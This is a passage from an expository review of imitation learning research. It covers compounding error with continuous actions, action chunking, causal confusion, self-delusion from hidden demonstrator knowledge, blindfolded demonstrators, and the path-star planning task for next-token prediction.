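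The guarantees also assume that the environment responds to actions as it did in the recordings. A car trained on dry roads may meet ice, and more recordings of dry roads would not help, as with the skid described earlier. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes an imitator that can stop before it does harm. It follows one policy that fits all the recordings, compares it with a small set of other policies that fit them equally well, and stops as soon as one of those would act differently.

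The program chooses the comparison policies using recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment that show the states but not the actions, such as dashcam footage from another city. The imitator is proven to stop rarely in the original environment and to perform almost as well as the demonstrator in the new one until it stops. The car in the example would pull over safely but not reach its destination. For deterministic policies that share parameters across steps, and when total loss is bounded, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the task.

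### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about whole runs requires the imitator to match the demonstrator exactly in most runs. It can do that when the actions are words or button presses. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a clone that turns the wheel by 3.001 degrees instead of 3 doesn't match the demonstrator exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get very close to a smooth function everywhere and still match it exactly almost nowhere. A guarantee based on counting the runs that contain any departure is then worthless, because every run contains one. The important question is whether later steps shrink these tiny errors or enlarge them.

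Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator's errors do not necessarily shrink even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, as when a pendulum swings in thick oil. Their main theorem concerns imitators that are simple in three ways: they respond only to the current state, their average response changes smoothly as the state changes, and any randomness in their actions is the same in every state.

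For any training method that produces imitators of this kind, there is a system in which the error under the imitator's control grows at least in proportion to 1.05<sup>*H*</sup> over *H* steps, until it reaches a fixed size. The system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. An error of one millionth growing 5% per step reaches 1 in about 283 steps.

The proof uses two systems, A and B, each with its own demonstrator. In the relevant part of the recordings, the state varies only up and down, and in that direction the two systems and their demonstrators behave identically, so no learner can tell from the recordings which system it is in. The demonstrators never make sideways errors, so the recordings contain none. The imitator will make some, because elsewhere in the task it has to copy a complicated curve that it can learn only approximately.

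Let *a* be the strength of the imitator's sideways response to a sideways error. For one setting of the construction, an imitator that has copied the up-and-down behaviour multiplies a sideways error at every step by

$$a + 1.5 \;\text{ in system A}, \qquad a - 0.875 \;\text{ in system B}$$

An error shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. Errors therefore shrink in system A only if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system B only if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value satisfies both. The best compromise is −0.3125, which makes errors grow by about 19% per step in either system, or roughly a thousandfold in 40 steps.

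An imitator that did nothing would avoid this runaway growth. System A is stable when left alone because its vertical and sideways motions damp each other. The demonstrator's recorded actions cancel part of that interaction, so an imitator that copies them faithfully removes the damping.

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type, the plain clone's errors in use grew during training even as its loss on held-out recordings fell. A developer watching only the loss would have thought the clone was improving. Over long runs, random actions did better than every trained policy they tried.

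The theorem proves only that such systems exist, not that most robots resemble them. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and the clone there did no worse as the runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. Only experiments can show how often real machines come close to the bad case.

Adding rewards would not remove the difficulty either. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the fixed recordings, including reinforcement learning on recordings with a score for each step. The recordings lack information about what happens away from the demonstrated path, and the scores don't add it. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

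Some systems are unstable without control. A stick balanced on a hand, for example, falls if the hand stops moving. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some such systems, whose state must have enough dimensions, errors in the worst case grow in proportion to 2<sup>*H*</sup>, again up to a fixed size. This time the theorem covers every imitator that has only recordings of undisturbed demonstrations, including imitators that have a memory, act at random or change their response abruptly.

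### Ways around exponential growth

In stable systems, more complicated imitators may be able to keep small errors from growing. A simple imitator fails in the two-system example because it has to settle on one response to small errors. An even simpler system doubles an error at each step and may or may not also reverse its sign. Without information about the sign, an imitator can apply −2*x* at one step and +2*x* at the next, where *x* is the current error. An error of 0.001 then either vanishes at once or becomes −0.004 and vanishes one step later. An imitator with a memory could instead infer the sign from the effect of its last action.

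Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the success of two techniques in robotics. The first, a diffusion policy, produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, which lets it choose between distinct actions instead of averaging them. Engineers usually justify it by pointing out that people do the same task in different ways, but in the simulation it beat plain cloning even though the demonstrator was perfectly consistent. In the second, action chunking, the imitator predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. This reduced the errors further. These results come from one artificial system, designed to be difficult.

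Changing the recordings can also limit the growth of errors, even in unstable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues show that even plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough around the usual path. Skilled demonstrators seldom provide such data on their own, because they make few errors to recover from.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to collect examples of correcting small errors. While the demonstrator performs the task, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out. The recording keeps the action the demonstrator intended, so it shows small disturbances and the right responses to them. The imitator trains on these runs but also needs undisturbed ones, because the disturbances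 can shift the whole path away from the one it should follow.

The added noise doesn't have to cover every possible state, because it enters the system through actions, as an imitator's errors do, and so pushes the system in the same directions. The noise has its largest effects where errors would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections there. Under smoothness assumptions, Zhang and colleagues proved that this reduces the growth of errors from exponential to at most roughly linear in the length of the task.

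On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents trained on disturbed demonstrations did about as well as those trained with DAgger. Performance collapsed under strong noise when the recordings contained the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones. The demonstrator finishes before training starts, so the method is still imitation alone. It may be impractical where a random jolt could ruin the work, as in very delicate manipulation.

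### Why action chunking works

Chunking can help even though a robot that ignores its camera for half a second cannot correct anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that in a stable system the imitator's own corrections can make its errors grow. While it carries out a fixed series of actions, it doesn't react to its errors, and the system's natural stability reduces them. They proved that with long enough chunks the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof also assumes that the imitator's predicted actions would be stable in some model of the system, even an inaccurate one.

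The benefit comes from carrying out the whole chunk. In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, imitators that predicted many actions but used only the first did much worse than those that carried out several. The imitator in this task commanded the position of the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller kept the hand near that position, so the system the imitator controlled was stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking did very badly there.

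Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that this is the main reason chunking helps robots in practice. They argue that chunking mostly makes up for a short memory. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator remembers what happened earlier. If a person pauses before inserting a part, two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so the policy may wait indefinitely. Carrying out a longer series of actions gets it past the pause.

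The researchers trained diffusion policies with two frames of memory on four simulated tasks and varied how many of 15 predicted actions each policy carried out before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number. With demonstrators whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, success was highest at or near a single action and generally fell as the number rose. In a furniture assembly task, they then gave a scripted demonstrator some habits that depended on information hidden from the policy, including pauses of unpredictable length, and carrying out more actions between observations again improved success.

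To find out how much compounding error contributed, they tried two treatments on the furniture task that should reduce it. If chunking helps mainly by limiting such errors, the treatments should make it less useful. One treatment was to train on more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations from the scripted demonstrator without hidden habits, the best policy carried out four actions at a time. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions changed only slightly.

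The other treatment was a version of DAgger in which the demonstrator corrected failed attempts. Three rounds, with 40 corrections in each, shifted the preference slightly towards shorter chunks for policies trained without the hidden habits, but had no noticeable effect for policies trained with them. The corrections contained the same pauses and repeated movements, so the policies' next action remained as uncertain as before.

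These findings conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they first appear to. The tool-hanging experiments used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error made chunking worthwhile with 100. As a further explanation, they suggest that the tool-hanging demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and removing its failures from the data may have made the remaining behaviour depend on more than the current state. They compared the two causes directly on only one task, so it is too early to say which matters more across robotics.

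If their explanation is right, a longer memory should make chunking less useful, and it did. As the furniture policies received more frames of human demonstrations, up to 20, the best number of actions to carry out at once fell from six to one or two. The other simulated tasks showed the same pattern. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, policies with eight frames of memory also did best with the shortest chunks tested. But a longer memory cannot supply information the robot's cameras never captured, and human demonstrators often rely on such information too.

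## What the demonstrator knew and the imitator cannot see

Recordings show what a demonstrator did but not why. An imitator may match them almost perfectly by relying on something that only coincided with the demonstrator's reason, and then fail when it acts on its own. Or the demonstrator may have acted on information that the imitator cannot observe. More recordings of the same kind may not fix either problem.

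### Mistaking a symptom for a cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same drives, one with the full view and the other with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's braking well. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the one with the full view doesn't, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

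In the recordings, the rule "brake if the light is on" is nearly always right. Suppose 1,000 frames of video contain ten stretches of braking, each 20 frames long, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it is 98% accurate. But once the network drives, the light depends on the network's own braking. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off even when someone is in the road.

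A clear sign of causal confusion is that an imitator performs worse when given extra input. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received overhead images, and another received the same images plus the car's recent path. The second network predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own.

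The researchers then produced the effect on purpose by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. On two simulated control tasks and the game Pong, clones with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it or never caught up. In Pong, the number improved the clone's predictions on held-out recordings but lowered its score in play, so a developer who looked only at the predictions would have kept it.

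In principle, imitation can overcome this. The brake-light rule differs from the driver's behaviour in every run that involves braking. By the earlier argument about whole runs, enough recordings would therefore rule it out if the network could represent the driver's real rule and training found it. In practice, a light is much easier to recognise than a pedestrian, and only 2% of the frames in the example show that the light is the wrong thing to watch. If the light and the pedestrian always appeared together, no method of copying could determine which one mattered.

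De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find out which inputs it should use. They either let the candidate versions act and compare their total rewards, or ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. Tens of test runs closed most of the gap on the two control tasks. But this requires a reward or a demonstrator who is still available, so it goes beyond imitation alone.

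Other remedies change only the training or the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses imitators that learn to repeat their previous action, with a method that needs no access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely on the fact that whoever collects the recordings can usually choose how each one starts. If a car starts with its brake light on and an empty road ahead, and the driver pulls away, the light was not a reason to brake. Under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the demonstrator, though they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

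The problem persists in recent robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites robot models that ignore their written instructions and respond to the camera's viewpoint instead. It also notes that some researchers consider these failures a form of compounding error and reject the causal explanation.

In one example, a large, fixed model controls a robot, and a human operator takes over when the model is about to fail. A small network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the model's. If the model proposes a movement of 5 mm and the operator makes one of 3 mm, the correction is −2 mm. If the small network receives the proposed 5 mm as an input, it can predict the operator's 3 mm from the camera images and subtract the 5. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same training problem as cloning the operator from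 scratch, so the network uses none of the large model's skill.

That equivalence holds however many corrections there are. More corrections could still produce a good clone of the operator, so the harm comes from having a small network and few corrections. Guo and colleagues withhold the proposed action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their full system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a part into a socket from 10% to 53%.

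### Taking one's own guesses as evidence

Hiding misleading inputs cannot help when the real cause is missing from the input. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that no camera can see. An imitator with no memory can only mix the speeds that the drivers chose with and without ice. One with a memory might detect the ice from how the car has been handling. But if it is going fast, it may also infer from its own speed that there is no ice, because a driver who had heard a warning wouldn't go fast.

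Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the demonstrator, who knows where it is, always opens the right one. The recordings show the choices and the prizes but not what the demonstrator was told.

An imitator that learns from these recordings opens each door half the time, which is the best it can do. Suppose it opens the left one. In the recordings, a demonstrator who chose left always had the prize on the left, so the usual rule for updating probabilities gives

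$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{chose left}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The demonstrator chooses left with probability 1 when the prize is on the left and probability 0 when it is on the right. After picking either door, the imitator predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there.

This calculation is correct for someone watching the demonstrator. It is wrong for the imitator, whose choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(·), which means that something other than the usual cause has set its value. The imitator picks left with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so

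$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{choose left})) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

The choice cancels out, and the imitator learns something only when the door opens.

With a single choice, the mistake makes a prediction wrong but doesn't change the imitator's behaviour. Ortega and colleagues show what happens over repeated choices in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

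Suppose the imitator starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That failure is three times as likely if another arm is best, so the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the demonstrator's, it also counts the choice of arm 3 as evidence, because the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The probability then rises to 33%. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Two of the three runs with the mistaken update settled mostly on a wrong arm. All three runs with the correct update came to favour the best arm.

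The argument extends to language models, because people write with knowledge that their text doesn't always reveal. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu. A model may produce the same sentence as a guess, then continue as if someone who had seen the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this effect with an invented conversation but don't measure it. They expect it to be small when the rest of the text makes the facts clear.

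### When a longer history helps

In the slot-machine game, an imitator that properly used the results of past pulls would eventually find the best arm. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a history lets an imitator catch up with a demonstrator who knows more. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout the run, the observations must eventually reveal it, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The imitator must also learn from the results of its own behaviour during training, as in DAgger or adversarial imitation. Under these conditions, its average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's as the run gets longer.

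DAgger helps here for a different reason than it does with compounding error. If the imitator opens the left door, a demonstrator who knows the prize's location will then, half the time, label the right-hand door as the one to open. The imitator learns that its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

Cloning from fixed recordings has no such guarantee, and Swamy and colleagues proved that in some problems its early mistakes prevent it from ever catching up. They simulated 2,000 rounds of a similar five-armed game with many combinations of demonstrator skill and feedback quality. Under some combinations the cloned policy matched the demonstrator, but under others it repeated its first, random choice forever, so it was right in only a fifth of runs. A small change in either skill or feedback quality could switch the outcome. The policy with the correct update succeeded whenever the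 feedback contained any information. Swamy and colleagues calculated both policies from exact formulas, so the failures weren't due to a small network or too little data.

The arithmetic of the earlier example suggests why the outcome can change so abruptly. If the best arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, a failure would count nine to one against an arm, which outweighs the six to one in its favor from having been chosen. A clumsier demonstrator also makes the delusion less likely, because its choices reveal less about what it knows. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the world responds unpredictably.

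Access to past steps also made cloning worse in two simulated robots that had to run at a speed known only to the demonstrator. On HalfCheetah, the imitator could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it was given the target speed after 200 steps. Cloned policies scored lower on average when they received the last five steps than when they received only the current one. DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

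Ortega and colleagues stressed that a bigger network or more recordings cannot remove the bias from ordinary cloning. Cloning trains a network to predict the next action of a demonstrator who also took all the previous ones, and the deluded policy is the correct solution to that problem. They considered learning the right policy from recordings alone an open problem, and said that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden facts.

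Vuorio and colleagues proved that an imitator can avoid the delusion if it has infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, in which the hidden fact stays fixed within each recording and every possible situation and action keeps recurring. Each recording then shows how the world responds under one hidden condition and what the demonstrator does there. The imitator can compare the responses to its own actions with those in the recordings, and copy what the demonstrator does in the recordings that match. Ortega's ideal imitator, described earlier, likewise learns only from the world's responses. The delusion is therefore a limit of next-action prediction, the method in general use, and some other ways of learning from recordings could avoid it. The practical version of Vuorio and colleagues' method needs far less data, but the imitator has to explore the environment first.

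*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) drops the requirement that the hidden fact stay fixed during a run and derives Swamy and colleagues' theoretical results as a special case.

### Copying a demonstrator that sees everything

Engineers sometimes create this gap in knowledge deliberately. A simulator can provide the exact position and speed of every joint of a robot, which makes it easier to train a skilled demonstrator by reinforcement learning. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the demonstrator. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) investigates when this works better than training the second network directly by reinforcement learning.

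Their answer depends mainly on how predictable the environment is. In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the true state, except that with a small probability δ it may be misleading. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, earlier observations help the imitator detect a misleading one. An imitator that used its whole history perfectly would then lose only an amount proportional to δ, however long the task.

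In an unpredictable environment, remembering past observations may not help the imitator. In the extreme case, the state is drawn independently at every step, so past observations give no information about the current state. If the imitator misreads the state 1% of the time and each state requires a different action, it will match the demonstrator throughout a 100-step run only about 37% of the time.

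Unlike an imitator, a network trained on reward can learn what works best given its own uncertainty. For example, a driver who knows which of two lanes is blocked will always steer into the open one. An imitator that can't tell which is blocked will choose a lane at random, because the driver goes left in some recordings and right in others. Trial and error could teach it to slow down, which the driver never needed to do.

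Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Without added noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three and learned faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the demonstrator. Cloning from fixed recordings was competitive on the walker but fell short on the dog and the humanoid. When they added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher levels. More frames of memory did not help the humanoid imitator but sometimes helped the network trained on reward.

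Song and colleagues also varied the length of the runs from 50 to 450 steps, without added noise. They rescaled the rewards so that length alone would make no difference, but the clone still fell further behind its demonstrator as the runs got longer. DAgger was less affected. Length had made almost no difference to Foster and colleagues' walker, whose clone received the same information as its demonstrator. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, here caused by the missing information, may matter more than a shortage of recordings. The comparison with the walker is suggestive, but the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of camera images.

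The best-performing demonstrator was not always the best one to imitate. For robots with a motor noise of 0.2, Song and colleagues trained demonstrators at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some demonstrators trained above 0.2 produced better imitators than the one trained at 0.2, and the difference was substantial on the humanoid. A likely reason is that a demonstrator used to noise acts similarly in similar states, so an imitator that confuses two of them loses less performance. The benefit disappeared when the robot's own motors had no noise.

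Song and colleagues did not study tasks in which the agent has to find missing information. Such tasks are especially hard to learn from a demonstrator who already has that information. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is never stops to listen for the frog, so the recordings contain no examples of listening for the agent to copy.

### Blindfolding the demonstrator

If knowing too much makes someone a poor demonstrator, hiding information from them might help. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested this with video games and a robot arm in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. They blocked part of the demonstrator's view but recorded the full picture, so the imitator could see more than the person it copied.

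In one game, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Twenty volunteers played the same mazes twice, once seeing the whole maze and once seeing only a small area around the mouse. On average, they took about 29 steps with the full view and 52 with the limited view. The researchers trained separate imitators on 2,000 recordings of each kind, from 100 mazes.

Both imitators did well on the training mazes. On new mazes, the imitator of the fully informed players scored 3.35 out of 10, and the imitator of the blindfolded players scored 6.37. The blindfolded players' longer recordings don't explain the difference, because training on 4,608 recordings from informed players, which contained slightly more steps in total, raised the score only to 3.65.

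The robot had to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. The blindfold was software that masked the hole in the demonstrator's camera view, so the demonstrator had to try the peg at different angles until it went in. The imitators in the table learned from 400 recordings of square and star-shaped pegs only.

| Peg | Copying informed demonstrators | Copying blindfolded demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
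| Square (in training) | 71% | 96% |
| Star (in training) | 67% | 96% |
| Plus (new) | 20% | 100% |
| Ellipse (new) | 17% | 96% |

The differences are large, but each figure comes from only 24 attempts. The researchers, who knew what they hoped to find, gave the robot's demonstrations themselves. The maze experiment is better evidence in that respect because it used outside volunteers.

The blindfold helps because it forces the player to search, so the recordings show how to search. A player who can see the whole maze works out the route mentally, so the recording shows only the route, and a network can fit 100 routes without learning to plan a new one. A blindfolded player follows a corridor, meets a dead end, turns back and tries another way. Those actions depend on what is nearby and what the player has already tried, and an imitator with a memory can respond to the same things in any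 maze. Similarly, a demonstrator who knows the right angle for a particular hole turns the peg straight to it, while a blindfolded one shows how to search for the angle.

Zisselman and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse the imitator can do than the best policy for each task. The part of the bound that concerns new tasks is proportional to

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where *I* measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and *m* is the number of tasks in the recordings. A blindfold that cut *I* to a quarter would tighten this part as much as four times as many tasks would. Another term rises if the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it covers the mazes but not the robot arm's continuous movements.

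The false evidence in the two-door game also disappears if the demonstrator doesn't know where the prize is. The demonstrator then opens the left door half the time wherever the prize is, so both the 1 and the 0 in the mistaken update become ½. The answer is ½, the same as with the intervention. An imitator can safely treat its own past choices as the demonstrator's if the demonstrator knew nothing that the imitator can't observe.

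Hiding too much from the demonstrator can hurt the imitator, however. In another test with the pegs, the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's view instead of masking the hole. With moderate noise, the imitator succeeded on 96% of attempts with the plus and 79% with the ellipse. With the heaviest noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and their imitator succeeded on 21% of attempts with the plus and 54% with the ellipse. The right amount to hide probably has to be found separately for each task. Searching also helps an imitator in a new maze, but it takes longer than going straight to the cheese.

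## Learning to plan ahead from examples of finished plans

A finished plan usually leaves out the search that produced it, as does a textbook proof or a route recorded by a player who could see the whole maze. This can make planning hard to learn even for an imitator that sees everything the demonstrator saw.

The order of the steps adds to the problem. A traveller with a noon flight counts back from noon to decide when to leave home, so the first step of the plan depends on the last. An imitator that produces the steps in order has to make the decision that needs the most foresight before it has written any of the later steps.

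### A puzzle with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reduced this difficulty to a puzzle called the path-star task. In one version, five arms lead out from a central node, each a chain of four more nodes. The network receives a shuffled list of the 20 links, or edges, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Each puzzle uses new random numbers as node names, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

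Suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 31, and the correct path is

$$7 \to 44 \to 12 \to 80 \to 31$$

The other four arms begin with 3, 19, 58 and 66. A person can solve the puzzle by working backward from 31. The edge into 31 comes from 80, the edge into 80 comes from 12, and the edge into 12 comes from 44, so after three lookups the person knows that the path has to begin with 44.

Language-model developers use teacher forcing, a training method in which the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, even if it would have written different ones itself. To predict 12, the network is given 44 and needs only the edge that begins with 44. Nodes 80 and 31 are just as easy to predict. The network needs to look ahead only when choosing among the five edges that begin with 7.

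A network that can follow edges but picks an arm at random gives the four nodes probabilities of 0.2, 1, 1 and 1. Its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and all of it comes from the first node. Following edges is easy, so the network learns it early, and after that the other three nodes provide no training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

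The first node alone gives the network little to learn from, because it shows only whether the whole chain of lookups came out right. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each of the three steps, there would be 1,000 possible chains, and a chain with two correct operations would score no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. They concede that the path-star task may break those assumptions, because it repeats a single operation. A network biased toward repeating the same operation would have only ten chains to try.

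Three networks were trained on 200,000 puzzles: GPT-Mini, a small transformer; GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model already trained on web text; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The table gives the share of new five-arm puzzles that each solved.

| Training | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Teacherless | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

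With ordinary training, all three networks learned to reproduce the training answers but did no better than chance on new puzzles. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This failure differs from compounding error, since the networks got the first step wrong in about 80% of puzzles and made almost no mistakes afterwards. A program could find the correct path by having the networks try all five arms, but then the program would be doing the search.

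As a control, teacherless training uses the same puzzles and answers but replaces the earlier path nodes the network sees with identical dummy symbols. The network has to predict the whole path from the graph, so it can't use the cheat. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved 99.0% of the puzzles. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it would if it worked backwards, since node 80 is one lookup from the goal and node 44 is three.

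The recordings therefore contained enough information to teach the first step. But teacherless training is unreliable. The two smaller networks could not learn even the training answers this way, and GPT-2 Large failed on graphs with 20 arms and on graphs with two much longer arms. Writing the path backwards worked far more reliably, because the network can then find each node with a single lookup from the one before.

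In a further test, GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to predict, and scored 18.9%. The first step is therefore hard even without the cheat, and the cheat removes the help that the later nodes could have given.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem may arise with fiction. Suppose a character betrays a friend and later turns out to have been a double agent. A network can learn to write the explanation from the betrayal already on the page, without learning that the author had to plan the explanation first. They did not test this, though later researchers built tests of creativity on the same idea.

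### Whether next-token prediction is to blame

Frydenlund (2024) made the first detailed challenge in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, arguing that much of the difficulty lay in how the puzzle presents the graph. Most chatbots use decoder-only networks, which process each part of a text without access to anything that comes later. In the original puzzle the goal comes after the graph, so such a network processes all the edges without information about which node is the goal. Shuffling the edges makes the task harder, because the next edge the network needs may come earlier or later in the list.

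Frydenlund tried easier formats with two to five arms, training each network 11 times. When the goal came first and each arm's edges stayed together in order, a small decoder-only network learned the task every time. Frydenlund later pointed out that in this format the network can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal. With shuffled edges, the decoder-only network never succeeded.

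Overfitting was another obstacle. There are so many possible puzzles that the same graph almost never appears twice with different goals, and the network can learn accidental patterns. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals. An encoder-decoder network, which reads the graph in both directions before writing, then learned the three-arm task by teacher forcing in up to 45% of attempts, but never learned the five-arm task. A larger network that reads everything in both directions and learns to fill in hidden nodes learned the five-arm task in every attempt. Frydenlund also proved that a decoder-only transformer can represent a solution, so a lack of capacity does not explain its failure to learn one.

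*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later showed that decoder-only networks can learn the shuffled puzzle. Training still used teacher forcing and next-token prediction, but with a constant supply of new puzzles and small changes to the task. One change hid or replaced some of the path nodes that the network sees. If 44 is hidden when the network has to predict 12, the network can find 12 by tracing back two steps from 31. This is a shorter version of finding 44, and learning it helps with the full problem.

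Frydenlund concludes that the network mainly lacks these easier sub-problems, since some other changes made the task learnable while leaving the cheat available. On this view, Bachmann and Nagarajan's extension of the argument to stories is unfounded, or at least very limited. But all these remedies became less reliable as the graphs grew, and no graph had more than five arms.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained networks to predict the description of the graph as well as the path, without using hidden nodes or a different loss. Trained on up to 50 million different puzzles, the networks solved more than 95% of new ones on most of the graphs tested. The same number of puzzles was not enough when the loss covered only the path. Trainin and colleagues think that predicting the description makes a network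 represent the graph's structure, but they don't explain the details.

The training of a base model resembles the version that worked, because the model learns to predict whole documents, including the statement of a problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead scored only the answer, as developers often do in supervised fine-tuning.

Fifty million puzzles is 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, and some graphs needed more. Trainin and colleagues compared next-token prediction with a diffusion language model, which begins with a blank answer and can fill in the positions in any order. The diffusion model learned to start at the goal and work backwards, and needed far fewer examples. The two kinds of network needed similar amounts of data when both had to predict only the first node, and also when both had to write the path backwards. Next-token prediction therefore needs more examples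 because the network has to make the hard choice first.

The learning curves support this explanation. The diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump. The next-token network's accuracy rose at the same point in training, stayed level for a long time, and then jumped again. The first jump probably came when both networks learned to follow single edges, which was all the diffusion model needed. Larger next-token networks reached the second jump sooner, but their accuracy still levelled off before it.

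Next-token networks also do much better when they have memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one very large path-star graph. The training examples showed every edge separately and the full path to some of the goals. The networks then found paths to goals whose full paths they had never seen.

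In these networks, nodes that were closer in the graph had more similar internal representations, even if they had never appeared together in training. The network can then choose the first step by picking the neighbour nearest the goal, without a chain of lookups. The researchers can't fully explain why networks store the graph this way. If the same thing happens with ordinary knowledge, a language model may plan routes better through a city it learned about in training than through one it sees only on a map in its prompt.

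The failure on the path-star task is therefore best described as poor sample efficiency, which the objective and the data format cause together. Next-token prediction can teach the first step, but on the original puzzles it uses most of the data on steps that need no foresight. Changing the format helps even if the objective stays the same. For example, *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds a future node from the path to the training text as a subgoal. Models trained on this text with ordinary teacher forcing could complete longer two-arm puzzles using subgoals they generated themselves.

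This rules out a limit on imitation in general, but imitation can still be too inefficient to work in practice. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the size of the graph, and few real planning problems have 50 million clean examples.

### Training that looks beyond the next step

Several newer methods learn more from each example by training the network to predict further ahead. They are still imitation, because every target comes from the recorded text or from what the network computes while reading it, and nothing scores the results of the network's actions.

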